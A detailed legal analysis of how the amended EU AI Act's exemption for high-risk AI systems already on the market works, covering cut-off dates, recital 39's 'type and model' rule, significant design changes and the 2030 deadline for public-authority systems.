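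Under the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product law, a manufacturer can place a finished product on the market by offering or agreeing to transfer it, even before delivery. A cloud subscription transfers no product, so it's unclear whether a signed order would count as placing the system on the market. A cautious provider would make sure that at least one customer had working access before the cut-off.

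Under Article 3(57) of the Act, a pilot that meets the conditions for real-world testing does not count as placing a system on the market or putting it into service. A firm that runs such a pilot with three employers in autumn 2027 and launches in January 2028 has launched too late for the exemption. A "beta version" that employers use to fill real vacancies, outside any formal test, probably does count, because the firm is supplying it for use in the course of its business.

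Now suppose a supermarket builds the tool itself and never sells it. The tool never goes on the market, but the supermarket puts it into service when it starts using it to rank real applicants. If it does so before the cut-off, the supermarket is exempt as both provider and deployer. Testing the tool on old applications counts as development, so a tool finished in November 2027 but first used on real applicants in January 2028 misses the cut-off. The supermarket would have to prove the date from its own records, since there is no sales contract.

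The definitions also produce a result that lawmakers probably didn't intend. The Act applies to providers and deployers outside the EU if someone uses the system's output in the EU. For example, an American company might use a tool in its New York office to rank candidates for a job in Berlin. If that tool has never been on the EU market or in service in the EU, Article 111(2), read literally, can't exempt it, however old it is.

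### Does every copy have its own date?

In most EU product law, "placing on the market" refers to each individual product, not the product type, according to the Blue Guide. If a manufacturer has sold the same toaster since 2025 and new safety rules start in 2028, the toasters it has already supplied can stay in shops and kitchens. Every toaster it first supplies after the rules start must meet them, so the manufacturer has to update the design or stop making it.

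Lawmakers took another approach in recital 39, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, and attached the exemption to the "type and model" of an AI system. If a provider lawfully placed at least one unit on the EU market or put it into service there before the cut-off, other units of the same type and model are also exempt, whenever they are sold. These later units need no extra certification and carry no extra duties as long as the design stays the same. If the design changes significantly after the cut-off, all the high-risk duties apply, including the conformity assessment.

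An employer who buys the November tool in 2029 therefore gets a copy covered by an exemption from 2027. The January tool, bought in the same week, must meet all the high-risk requirements. Under the Blue Guide's approach, both tools would have to meet them.

The idea was already in the Commission's proposal. In *EU's AI Omnibus Proposal Offers 10 Key Changes For Cos*, Cooley lawyers Van Eecke and Eastwood (2025) called it "a significant divergence from the compliance approach taken for physical products", such as electronics.

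Recital 39 may widen the exemption more than the delay does. The 2024 Act had no equivalent recital. Lawmakers present the new one as a clarification, and the exemption may always have been meant to work this way. But if the usual product rule applied to the 2024 text, only the copies of a hiring tool supplied before August 2026 would have been exempt, even if the tool had been on sale since 2023. New customers after that date would have needed a compliant version, and the exempt copies would have disappeared as employers replaced them. Under recital 39, the provider can keep supplying the old version to new customers. Soares's warning that systems could stay outside the Act permanently is therefore much stronger if recital 39 holds.

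### What are a "type and model" and a "unit" of software?

Article 3 defines neither term. Both are easy to apply to an X-ray machine, which has a model number for the design and a serial number for the individual machine. Software has no obvious equivalent of either number.

Recital 39 refers to the type and model of an AI *system*, so "model" there can't mean the AI model inside the product, such as a large language model. A CV tool and a credit-scoring tool may run on the same language model, but they are different systems with different purposes. A firm that builds a new hiring tool in 2029 can't claim the exemption just because the underlying language model dates from 2026.

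Version numbers aren't a reliable guide either. If every numbered update created a new type and model, most cloud tools would lose the exemption within weeks, and there would be little point in asking whether a change was *significant*. The product name isn't reliable either. If a firm sells a keyword-matching program in 2027 and replaces it with a language model in 2029 under the same name, it is hard to call the two the same model. The most sensible reading is that a type and model is a product with a particular design and intended purpose. Whether an updated system is still the same model then depends largely on what counts as a change in design.

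Customised tools are harder to classify. Suppose the firm trains a separate ranking component for each employer on that employer's past hires. The code is the same for everyone, but the component that ranks applicants for a 2029 customer didn't exist in 2027. The firm could argue that its design consists of the code and the training method, which haven't changed. A supervisory authority could answer that the training data largely determine who gets an interview, and that this employer's data might contain a bias absent from earlier customers' data. The authority's argument seems stronger, but recital 39 doesn't settle the question.

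The word "unit" is equally hard to apply to a cloud service. A firm that installs a separate copy on each employer's computers supplies a new unit every time, but a firm that runs one program for all its customers arguably has only one unit. It placed that unit on the market in November 2027, and employers who sign up in 2029 gain access to it. On that view, the cloud firm would be exempt in 2029 even under the Blue Guide's approach, while the firm that installs copies would have to comply. Recital 39 treats the two firms alike, which is a good argument for it because applicants face the same risk in both cases.

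A change of ownership shouldn't matter, because the exemption covers all "operators" of an older system, including providers, deployers, importers and distributors. The effect of rebranding is less certain. Under Article 25 of the Act, a company that puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system normally becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. But if a payroll company rebrands the November tool in 2029 without changing its design, the tool is still of a type and model that was on the market in time, so the company could plausibly claim the exemption even though it had nothing to do with the tool in 2027.

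Recital 39 sets no minimum number of sales. In principle, the firm could supply one free copy to an employer on 1 December 2027 and sell thousands later. The supply would have to be real, because the Court of Justice doesn't let companies rely on EU law for abusive ends. A sale that existed only on paper would be risky, but one small customer who actually used the tool would probably be enough.

The first unit must also have reached the market "lawfully". This must refer to the law in force at the time, since the Act's high-risk requirements didn't yet apply. AI for medical diagnosis that lacked a certificate required by the Medical Devices Regulation, for instance, wouldn't have been lawfully on the market, so its sale shouldn't protect later copies. The answer is less clear if the CV firm broke the GDPR when it collected its training data. The GDPR regulates what companies do with personal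 data and doesn't license software for sale, so a court might treat the violation as separate from the sale. But it might instead decide that a tool built on unlawfully processed data never lawfully reached the market.

### How much weight does a recital carry?

The "type and model" rule, the single unit and the word "lawfully" appear only in recital 39, not in Article 111(2). An online guide to the amending regulation, *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, gives the usual view that recitals "do not bind on their own" but that authorities and courts use them to interpret the articles.

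In *Nilsson* (case C-162/97, 1998), the Court of Justice held that the preamble to an EU law has no binding force and that nobody can rely on it to depart from the law's provisions. In *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005), it added that a recital can't justify an interpretation clearly contrary to a provision's wording. Recital 39 can therefore resolve an ambiguity in Article 111(2), but it can't override clear text.

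Suppose an employer rejects an applicant in 2029 after ranking her with a new copy of the November tool, and she argues in court that the Act applied. She could point out that the Act uses EU product law's standard definition of "placing on the market", and that the employer's copy first reached the market in 2029. Recital 39 refers to later units that "continue to be placed on the market", which implies that each unit has its own date. She could add that courts tend to read exceptions narrowly, particularly in a law that protects fundamental rights.

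The wording of Article 111(2) would give the provider a good answer. The article exempts "AI systems" unless "those systems" undergo significant changes in "their designs", and a design normally belongs to a whole product line rather than a single copy of a program. The Act also treats a system as a product line elsewhere. A provider assesses and registers its CV tool once, not separately for each customer.

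Since the article can be read both ways, a court would probably follow the reading lawmakers chose in the recital. Supervisory authorities have little reason to do otherwise unless the Court of Justice rejects that reading. If the Court rejected it, the employer who bought the tool in November 2027 could keep using its exempt copy, but the customers of 2029 would need a compliant version.

The same uncertainty could help a provider whose first sale was unlawful. The provider could cite *Nilsson* and argue that Article 111(2) doesn't expressly require the sale to be lawful. That argument would probably fail, because "placed on the market" can be read as "lawfully placed on the market" without contradicting the article.

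### How far did the cut-off dates move?

The 2024 Act set one cut-off for all high-risk systems, 2 August 2026, even though the duties for Annex I systems were due to start a year later. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* reproduces the original timetable. If the new wording sets each group's cut-off on the day its rules start, the dates have moved as follows.

| Route | Old cut-off | New cut-off | Cut-off moved by | Duties moved by |
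|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III (use) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months | 16 months |
| Annex I (product) | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2028 | 24 months | 12 months |

A system must be on the market *before* the cut-off, so the last safe days are 1 December 2027 and 1 August 2028.

Annex I systems get an extra year because the change closes a gap in the old law. Under the 2024 Act, a surgical robot with AI that first went on sale in January 2027 would have missed the cut-off for the exemption, but its maker's duties wouldn't have started until August 2027. The maker could have sold the robot for seven months without meeting the high-risk requirements and would then have had to comply. Now the robot is exempt. In both groups, a private system will either be exempt because it launched early enough or have to comply from launch, so the start of the rules won't force any provider to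 bring an unchanged private system into compliance.

The delay also helps systems that were on the market before August 2026 and so were already exempt. Only significant changes made "as from that date", meaning from the cut-off onwards, end the exemption. Suppose a provider has sold a hiring tool since 2023 and rebuilds it around a language model in spring 2027. Under the old wording, which artificialintelligenceact.eu prints beside the new one, the rebuild would have come after the cut-off and brought the tool under the Act. The new cut-off is later than the rebuild, so the tool stays exempt. Providers of older Annex III systems therefore have sixteen more months to redesign them without losing the exemption.

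### Which date is "the date of application of Chapter III"?

The new cut-offs in the table depend on an interpretation. Article 111(2) now refers to "the date of application of Chapter III referred to in Article 113", and Chapter III has no single date of application. Under the amended Article 113, reproduced in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the general starting date for the Act is 2 August 2026, with a list of exceptions. The parts of Chapter III start on four dates:

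- **2 August 2025:** Section 4, on the authorities and outside bodies involved in conformity assessment.
- **2 August 2026:** Section 5, on standards, conformity assessment and registration, which follows the general date because none of the exceptions covers it.
- **2 December 2027:** Sections 1 to 3, on classification, requirements and duties, for Annex III systems.
- **2 August 2028:** the same three sections for Annex I systems.

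If the cut-off were either of the two earlier dates, the November 2027 tool would not be exempt.

The 2025 date is implausible because it would make the exemption narrower than it was in the 2024 Act, even though lawmakers wrote in recital 39 that they wanted to give providers "sufficient time".

The case for August 2026 is somewhat better, since it is both the Act's general starting date and the old cut-off. But lawmakers deleted that date from Article 111(2), which would have been pointless if they had wanted to keep it. In recital 39, they also describe the exempt systems as those on the market before "the relevant provisions" apply. For a high-risk system, those are Sections 1 to 3, which classify it and impose the duties.

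The Commission's explanation of the delay supports this. In slides presented to national officials in December 2025, included in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2025), the Commission explained that no system counts as high-risk until Section 1 applies, because that section contains the classification rules. The slides dealt with other articles, such as the one on explaining decisions to the people affected, so they are only indirect evidence about the exemption. But the same reasoning applies to it, since it would be strange to fix the cut-off for older high-risk systems before the law recognised any high-risk systems.

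The better view is that there are now two cut-offs, one for each date on which the rules start. The law firm Slaughter and May takes this view in *AI momentum shows no sign of slowing* (late July 2026), writing that "the new application dates" govern the exemption too. This point is less obvious because lawmakers wrote "the date", in the singular, and the 2024 Act applied one cut-off to both groups although their duties started a year apart. Someone could therefore argue that 2 December 2027 is the cut-off for everything. AI in a surgical robot launched in spring 2028 would then miss the exemption and have to comply that August. On the better view, the cut-off for the robot is in August 2028, when its rules start.

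A single cut-off in August 2028 would make even less sense, because it would exempt the rival's January 2028 tool from rules that already applied and that the tool had to meet to be sold lawfully.

Some systems fall under both Annex III and Annex I. Software that sorts emergency patients by urgency has a use listed in Annex III and may also be a medical device. If its provider first sells it in March 2028, it misses the Annex III cut-off but meets the Annex I one. Article 111(2) has no rule for this case. The provider would be safer to comply, because the system's use makes it high-risk under Annex III from December 2027.

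Lawmakers could have avoided this problem by writing the two dates into the article. Recital 39 refers to "the date specified in Article 111(2)", although the article no longer specifies one for the exemption.

### Was there a gap for systems launched after August 2026?

In late May 2026, before the final text became law, the compliance website Tech Jacks Solutions reported that legal analysts thought the exemption's cut-off might still be 2 August 2026, despite the delay to the rules (*The EU AI Act Window That Falls Through the Cracks*, 2026). In that case, firms that launched systems between then and December 2027 would get the later start date but no exemption. The website attributed this reading to a client alert by the law firm Gibson Dunn and to commentary in The Lens, both of which it dated to 27 May, and said the Commission had not confirmed it.

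Gibson Dunn's *EU AI Act Omnibus Agreement* (27 May 2026) lists the new start dates for high-risk systems but doesn't discuss Article 111 or an exemption for high-risk systems already on the market. The only grace period it describes for existing systems is for marking AI-generated content. In July, Slaughter and May wrote on its technology blog, The Lens, that the new dates do apply to the exemption.

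The doubt was reasonable, though, and another firm had raised it three weeks earlier. On 7 May, just after the negotiators reached their deal, Simmons & Simmons' *Provisional agreement reached on AI Omnibus package to amend EU AI Act* (2026) listed several points that would stay unclear until the text was available, including whether the new law would extend the exemption to systems launched before the delayed start dates. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 had covered systems on the market before the new rules applied, as Van Eecke and Eastwood had explained, but the negotiators could have dropped that part.

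The final wording settles the cut-off date for practical purposes. After the final text was published, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gave 2 December 2027 as the cut-off for Annex III systems. Someone could still argue for August 2026 because Section 5 of Chapter III began to apply then, but they would have to explain why lawmakers removed that date.

Even if the warning had been right, a firm that launched a hiring tool in early 2027 would have had no high-risk duties until December of that year. It would have lost only its exemption from those duties after that. Tech Jacks Solutions advised firms with a finished product to speed up and launch before 2 August 2026, but the law as adopted gives a firm with a hiring tool until 1 December 2027 to do so.

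## What change brings an exempt system under the Act?

If the CV tool first sold in November 2027 is still in use in 2032, it will be exempt from the Act unless there has been a significant change in its design since the cut-off. Lawmakers described this test in three places and worded it differently each time.

### How do the three texts differ?

Only Article 111(2) is binding. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu shows its old and new versions side by side. Both refer to "significant changes in their designs", so lawmakers moved the date in 2026 but kept the test.

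Recital 177 of the 2024 Act (European Commission, *Recital 177*) refers to changes in "design or intended purpose". Under the recital, a significant change is "equivalent in substance" to a substantial modification, a term the Act defines.

Recital 39 of the 2026 law, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, contains two standards. Providers may keep supplying new copies of an exempt system as long as its design "remains unchanged", but only a "significant change" to the design obliges them to comply with the Act.

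"Unchanged" in recital 39 is better read as "not significantly changed", because the binding article requires a significant change before an exempt system comes under the Act, and so does the last sentence of the recital. An authority could reasonably argue for the literal reading, which would stop a provider from selling new copies after even a trivial redesign. Only recital 39 spells out the right to sell new copies, so a provider that relies on it should arguably accept its condition.

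The more important question is whether a change of purpose counts. Suppose the provider starts selling the CV tool in 2029 for choosing which employees to dismiss, without changing the code. Under Article 111(2) alone, the provider could argue that the system is still exempt because its design is the same. It could add that the Medical Devices Regulation names both design and purpose in its article on older devices, so EU lawmakers know how to include purpose when they want to. Under recital 177, however, the change of purpose would end the exemption.

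The authority would probably win this dispute. An Annex III system is high-risk because of its purpose, so a tool for choosing whom to dismiss is arguably a different high-risk system, first supplied in 2029.

Under Article 111(2), a significant change brings all operators of the system under the Act, so the supermarket's duties would start as well as the provider's. Recital 39 mentions only the provider's duty to comply after such a change.

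### What is a substantial modification?

Article 3(23) of the Act contains the definition. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, analyses it for CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. It has four elements:

1. There is a change to an AI system.
2. The change comes after the system's first supply or first use.
3. The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment.
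4. The change either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, such as those on data, accuracy and human oversight, or modifies the intended purpose covered by that assessment.

The rival CV tool, first sold in January 2028, needs a conformity assessment. Suppose its provider states in that assessment that it will retrain the ranking model every year on new applications, and sets limits within which accuracy must stay. If accuracy stays within those limits after the 2029 retraining, the retraining isn't a substantial modification. But if the provider adds an unplanned feature that scores video interviews, the tool probably counts as a new system and needs a new assessment.

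Providers of assessed systems therefore have a reason to plan ahead. Schnurr points out that they can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment, which affects how many later changes will require another one.

### What if there was no initial assessment?

The November 2027 tool never had to go through a conformity assessment, but almost every part of the definition depends on one. The provider can't have foreseen a change in an assessment it never made. It is hard to say that a change "affects" compliance with requirements the tool may never have met. No one assessed the tool for a particular purpose, either.

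Makers of Annex I systems are in a slightly better position. The maker of a surgical robot, for example, will have a file from the check under medical device law, but that check didn't cover all of the AI Act's requirements.

There are at least three ways to apply the definition anyway. The most literal reading is that a system without an initial assessment can never undergo a substantial modification. The exemption would then never end, and the condition in Article 111(2) would have no effect. Courts avoid readings with that result, so relying on this one would be risky for a provider.

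A stricter approach is to treat every change as unforeseen, since the provider foresaw none in an assessment. Any change that affects how well the tool meets the Act's requirements would then end the exemption. The Cyber Resilience Act offers some support for this approach. Its definition of substantial modification, as Schnurr summarises it, covers changes that affect compliance or modify the purpose, and it does not separately require that the change be unforeseen. But the result is harsh, because the November tool could lose its exemption through routine retraining that would have no consequences for the assessed rival.

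The remaining option is to compare the changed system with the system as it stood at the cut-off, and ask whether the change creates a new risk or worsens an existing one. Lawmakers called the two concepts equivalent "in substance", which allows this reading, and the Blue Guide also supports it. Schnurr summarises the Guide's test as a rule of thumb: a change is substantial if it falls outside the risks the manufacturer first assessed, it introduces a new danger or makes the product riskier, and it calls for extra safeguards. This is probably the best reading, because an authority can apply it without an earlier assessment and without treating every update as decisive.

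The European Commission hasn't clearly endorsed any of these readings. It writes in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the Act applies to older high-risk systems only if they are "significantly modified", which blends the two terms without explaining either. Schnurr raises the missing baseline only for general-purpose AI systems, such as chatbots, to which he finds the framework "not identically applicable". The criteria he proposes for assessed systems include significant effects on performance, bias or robustness, and new functions that add risk. These criteria best fit the comparison with the cut-off version.

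A provider might try to create its own baseline by writing down, on 30 November 2027, every change it expects to make over the next decade. It could later argue that it had foreseen them all. An authority should give such a plan little weight because nobody has to test it. When a provider plans changes in a conformity assessment, by contrast, it has to show that the system will still meet the requirements afterwards.

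Many small changes could also amount to a significant one. A provider might replace the whole tool piece by piece over five years without any single change looking significant. Article 111(2) refers to "changes" in the plural, and recital 39 implies a comparison with the design as it was when the exemption began. An authority should therefore be able to compare the 2032 version with the 2027 version, even if each yearly update was minor.

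### Which changes would count?

Suppose the provider of the November tool makes each of the following changes in 2029.

The easiest case is a patch that stops outsiders from reading applicants' CVs without changing how the tool ranks them. Schnurr notes that the Blue Guide treats software updates as maintenance if they don't affect compliance with the applicable requirements. The patch does bear on the Act's cybersecurity requirement, but only by making the tool safer, and it would be perverse to bring the tool under the Act for that.

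Routine retraining is harder to classify. In one of Schnurr's examples, an HR department retrains a hiring model on the latest twelve months of applications, and the tool's performance shifts slightly across demographic groups. He treats this as a grey area even for an assessed system. For an exempt one, the sensible approach is to compare the results before and after retraining. In an invented example, the applicants are similar in both years, and the tool shortlisted 30% of female applicants before retraining. If the share fell to 29%, little would have changed. If it fell to 20%, the provider would struggle to call the change insignificant, even though it used the same method and the same kind of data.

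Replacing the underlying language model is the technical change most likely to end the exemption. The language model does the ranking, so a new one can make different mistakes and favour different applicants, even if the tool's purpose, screens and instructions to the model stay the same. In Schnurr's version of this case, a newer model significantly affects predictive accuracy. He thinks the answer for an assessed tool depends on whether the provider anticipated the swap. The November tool has no assessment in which its provider could have anticipated it. A minor release of the same model might not end the exemption if it leaves the rankings almost unchanged.

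Next, the supermarket lowers the score an applicant needs to reach the shortlist, using a setting the provider built in. This could affect more people than retraining would, but it is hard to call it a change in design, because the adjustable threshold was part of the original design. The answer should be different if the provider turns the threshold into an automatic rejection rule, because no recruiter would then review the applicants below it.

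Adding a language can be trivial or important. Translating the menus into Polish doesn't affect applicants, but if the provider lets the tool rank CVs written in Polish, it will judge a new group of people, perhaps less accurately. That change could be significant even if the language model could already read Polish and the provider only removed a restriction. Schnurr finds a similar case ambiguous too, in which a company extends a tool from entry-level jobs to all its vacancies without adding data or functions.

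Finally, the provider may sell the tool for a new use. Schnurr thinks it is safe to assume that a shift from one use listed in Annex III to another is substantial, but finds an expansion within a single listed use less clear. If a change of purpose counts at all, a move from hiring to credit scoring should therefore end the exemption, at least for the new use.

A provider can prepare for this by describing the tool's purpose broadly before the cut-off. If it sells the tool in 2027 for "evaluating candidates and employees in all roles", it can later say that promotion decisions were always part of the purpose. A broad purpose means more testing for an assessed tool but adds almost no burden for an exempt one.

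The Commission's draft guidelines on classification may help providers claim the exemption. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a system marketed as broadly applicable has a purpose that includes high-risk uses unless the provider consistently limits or excludes them. The rule is meant to classify more systems as high-risk, but a provider of a general office assistant could cite it to argue that the assistant was already a high-risk hiring system in 2027 and is therefore exempt. An authority could reply that vague marketing shouldn't exempt a system for uses nobody had offered.

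### What about systems that keep learning?

Some tools change without anyone releasing an update. A CV-screening tool might learn from which applicants recruiters invite to interview and adjust its rankings every night.

Under Article 43(4), changes to an assessed system don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance in the initial conformity assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Schnurr adds that the changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment.

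An exempt provider has neither document, so it can't use this rule as written. On the strict approach, the tool could lose its exemption within weeks of the cut-off. The provider would answer that the design is the learning method, which hasn't changed, and that different rankings are just what the method produces. But if that answer were always accepted, the tool could keep changing for years, and even learn to reject most older applicants, without its design ever counting as changed.

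Comparing the system with its state at the cut-off avoids both extremes. The provider could let the tool learn as long as its accuracy and its treatment of different groups stayed close to what they were then. To show this, the provider would need test results from around the cut-off date, which the Act doesn't require it to have.

### What if a customer makes the change?

Under Article 25 of the Act, a customer who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. Schnurr gives the example of a retailer whose HR department takes a tool assessed for ranking outside applicants and uses it to judge employees for promotion. The department feeds in performance reviews and attendance data, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. He thinks this is likely to be a substantial modification if it wasn't foreseen in the initial assessment.

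If the supermarket did the same to the exempt November tool in 2029, it would probably take on all the provider's duties, including the conformity assessment. It would have to document training data it had never seen.

Under the 2026 law's new Article 25(2), reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the original provider must cooperate closely with the new one. It must hand over sufficient technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. An original provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, but that exception doesn't seem to apply to a CV tool that was high-risk from the start.

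It's less clear whether an exempt provider has to cooperate at all. The supermarket could argue that its change ended the exemption for everyone involved with that system. The software firm could answer that it changed nothing. Even if the supermarket won, the firm couldn't hand over documents it never wrote.

If one retailer modifies its copy of a system, a second retailer with an unmodified copy should keep its exemption. Article 25(2) suggests this because it ends the original provider's role only for "that specific AI system".

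### What guidance is there?

Article 96 of the Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification. The European Commission's *Article 96*, which includes the 2026 changes, gives no deadline for them, although it sets one of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on how the Act fits with product laws. The Commission planned to develop the substantial modification guidelines during 2026, according to a repost of its *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. In June, Schnurr still described them as forthcoming, and no public draft seems to have appeared by early December. Providers therefore have no official examples for AI systems yet.

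The Commission's FAQ is a poor substitute because it still gives 2 August 2026 as the cut-off for the exemption. Like Soares's article, it also gives the wrong deadline for systems used by public authorities, 31 December 2030.

The Commission has at least offered a numerical threshold for general-purpose AI models. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission generally presumes a change is significant if it takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. The Commission expected few current modifications to reach that level. A similar threshold would work badly for hiring tools, because changing a tool from ranking applicants to rejecting them automatically takes almost no computing power and can matter more to them than weeks of model training.

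Medical device rules offer a better precedent. Their grace period for older devices also ends early if a device's design or purpose changes significantly. The Medical Device Coordination Group, a body of national authorities, explains which changes count as significant in its guidance MDCG 2020-3, revised in 2023. Schnurr recommends the guidance as a model because it combines a decision flowchart with examples of significant and non-significant software changes.

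Broadly, the guidance treats a new software architecture, a changed algorithm or a new diagnostic function as signs of a significant change. The same goes for replacing a user's input with an automatic control loop. Security updates and corrections of errors that pose no safety risk don't normally count as significant changes.

Under this approach, the security patch would not bring the CV tool under the Act. A new language model or automatic rejection probably would, because the first changes the algorithm and the second replaces a recruiter's input. The approach is less helpful on retraining, which changes the learned values that produce the ranking but not the code or the training method.

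The comparison also has limits. Makers of older devices can usually ask the outside body that certified the product to confirm that a change isn't significant. The provider of an exempt hiring tool will often have no such body, so with a flowchart it would have to decide for itself whether a change is significant.

Schnurr also points to draft Commission guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act. The test in the guidance is whether a software update introduces new ways to attack a product or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks, and there are worked examples of updates that do and don't meet it. He thinks the method would carry over to AI better than the thresholds would, because the Cyber Resilience Act deals only with cybersecurity.

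### Will frequent updates end the exemption anyway?

A strong objection to Soares and her sources is that AI products change so often that few will stay exempt for long. Schnurr says short update cycles are common in the industry, and several of the ordinary updates he discusses could change a system's risks. A hiring tool with a 2027 language model may look badly dated by 2030, and customers will expect something better. Companies that host language models also retire old versions, so a provider that depends on one may have to replace it.

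But frequent updates needn't be significant. A provider could release a hundred security patches and new screen layouts without affecting the exemption. It could also run an openly available language model on its own servers and keep the same version for as long as it liked. Many high-risk systems don't use a language model. A credit-scoring formula with fixed weights, for example, can run for years with little change.

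The exemption also gives providers a reason to avoid significant changes, or at least to avoid classifying changes as significant. Under the Blue Guide, a provider that modifies an assessed product doesn't have to repeat tests on the parts the change didn't affect. An exempt provider has no earlier tests under the Act to rely on, so one significant change brings the full cost of compliance. To avoid that cost, a provider might leave the ranking model unchanged and improve only the interface. It might also sell the improvements as a separate product, which would have to comply, while the old one stayed exempt.

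This could make an exempt tool worse for the people it assesses. Suppose the provider discovers in 2029 that the tool marks women down, and could fix this by retraining the model on better data. If retraining might end the exemption, the provider has a reason to leave the bias in place. Discrimination law gives it a reason to fix the bias, but only if the provider or its customers fear that someone will notice.

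Under the medical device guidance, corrective changes that an authority has accepted don't count as significant, which avoids part of this problem. The AI Act's definition has no such exception, and it refers to changes that "affect" compliance without specifying whether for better or worse. The Commission could state in its guidelines that a change that only reduces a risk doesn't end the exemption. Providers would then try to present more updates as safety fixes, so the Commission would have to ask for evidence, such as test results from before and after the change.

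On balance, the reply is convincing for products that compete on the quality of their AI, especially those that rely on someone else's language model. It is much weaker for simple, stable systems and for tools whose customers care more about price than new features. Systems whose providers improve them least will therefore tend to stay exempt longest.

### Who would notice a significant change?

In most cases, the provider would be the first to know about a change and would also decide whether it was significant. The Act doesn't require providers to register an exempt system, document its design or tell anyone that they rely on the exemption.

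Providers face more checks if they avoid the high-risk rules the other way, by concluding that a system with a listed use isn't high-risk. They have to register the system, and under recital 22 of the 2026 law national authorities should be able to ask for their written assessment. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a set of slides for national officials, adds that authorities can override the provider's conclusion and fine it for circumventing the rules, and that anyone who suspects this can complain. A provider that concludes its CV tool isn't high-risk therefore has to leave a record, but the provider of an exempt tool doesn't, even if everyone agrees that the tool is high-risk.

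People could also complain about an exempt tool once it had changed significantly, because the Act would then apply to it. But a rejected applicant may not know that the supermarket used AI, let alone that the provider replaced the language model in March.

The best evidence of a change may come from the provider's own marketing. A firm that puts a more powerful language model in its hiring tool will usually want customers to know, so an authority could start with press releases, release notes and sales contracts. Former employees and competitors that had to pay for compliance might also come forward. Unannounced retraining is much harder to detect. An outsider could compare how the tool ranks the same CVs before and after, but only if they had tested it before the retraining.

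The missing records could also hurt the provider if a dispute reached an authority or a court, because whoever relies on an exception generally has to show that it applies. A careful provider would therefore keep a dated copy of the tool as it stood at the cut-off, with its model, settings, instructions and test results, and a log of every later change. Without these records, the provider might be unable to prove in 2032 that it was still selling the same system.

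## Which rules bind an exempt system all the same?

Soares warned that sensitive systems could escape the EU's oversight. Whether they could depends on how well the rules that still bind them replace the Act's high-risk duties.

### Who must comply by 2030?

The exemption is temporary for systems "intended to be used by public authorities", which must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design never changes. If a welfare office has assessed benefit claims with the same software since 2025, both the office and its supplier must meet the high-risk duties by that date. A significant change after the cut-off ends the exemption early, so if the supplier rebuilds the software in 2028, the duties start then.

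Lawmakers kept the August 2030 deadline for public-sector systems when they postponed the high-risk rules. Older Annex III systems in the public sector originally had four years from the start of the rules to comply, and now have two years and eight months. The delay therefore doesn't move their compliance date, but it does give authorities more time to acquire systems that don't comply. Because Recital 39 doesn't distinguish between public and private buyers, a ministry could apparently buy a new copy of an exempt tool in 2029 and use it until the deadline without meeting the duties.

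AI components of the EU's large border, asylum and justice databases, listed in Annex X, have until 31 December 2030 to comply if they were on the market or in service before 2 August 2027. These databases include the Schengen Information System, which police and border guards search for wanted people, and Eurodac, which holds asylum seekers' fingerprints. Lawmakers didn't move this cut-off in 2026, as the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows, so a newer component could have to comply before older ones. If an EU agency adds an AI component to the visa database in October 2027, for example, it would miss the cut-off for the December 2030 deadline but still qualify for the general exemption in Article 111(2). As a system for public authorities, it would have to comply by August 2030, five months before the older components. One could also read Article 111(2) as excluding every component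 of these databases, in which case the October component would have to comply as soon as the rules start.

The harder cases arise because the Act doesn't define "public authority". The provider of the November 2027 CV tool might sell it to both supermarkets and ministries. The provider's instructions and sales materials help determine what a system is for, under the definition of "intended purpose" in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text. If the provider offers the tool to "public and private employers" in its brochure, the tool is intended for public authorities.

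On a literal reading, the 2030 deadline would then cover all of the tool's deployers, including the supermarket. That would shrink the exemption considerably, since many hiring, education and medical products are sold to both the public and private sectors. The supermarket would lose its exemption because of a brochure aimed at public-sector customers, so it's more sensible to apply the deadline only to the ministries and to the provider's supply to them, and to leave private customers exempt.

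Private customers might benefit anyway, because once the provider has added logging and an override button for the ministries, it may be cheaper to give everyone the same version. But the provider could also sell a compliant version to the public sector and leave the private one unchanged.

In the opposite case, a provider excludes public bodies in its terms of use and then sells the tool to a ministry. Under those terms, the tool isn't intended for public authorities, but a regulator should give them little weight because the sales contract is better evidence of what the provider intended.

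Private contractors are harder to classify, such as a company that runs job centres for a ministry and uses AI to decide who qualifies for support. Several entries in Annex III, including those on benefits and policing, cover systems used by public authorities "or on behalf of" them. Article 111(2) omits those words, and Article 27 lists private firms that provide public services separately from public bodies. Lawmakers evidently knew how to include contractors, so on a literal reading the company stays exempt after 2030.

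There are two good replies to this. The Act defines a deployer as whoever uses a system "under its authority", so if the ministry chooses the tool and sets the rules for using it, the ministry may be the real deployer. For policing, the Act's definition of a law enforcement authority includes private bodies to which national law gives public powers. The Court of Justice similarly held in *Fish Legal* (2013) that privatised English water companies could be public authorities if they had special legal powers. That case concerned a directive on environmental information with its own broad definition of a public authority, so it is only a rough guide. A contractor that decides people's legal entitlements should probably count as a public authority, while a private school with some public funding probably shouldn't.

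### Which parts of the Act apply whatever a system's age?

The bans in Article 5 cover every AI system regardless of when it reached the market, as the European Commission confirms in its FAQ. If the CV tool also inferred applicants' emotions from video interviews, it would fall under the ban on emotion recognition at work, which the Commission's 2025 guidelines extend to recruitment. The new ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent also covers older systems, because lawmakers added it to the passage of Article 113 that Article 111(2) refers to. But the bans are narrow, and none covers a CV tool that only ranks women too low.

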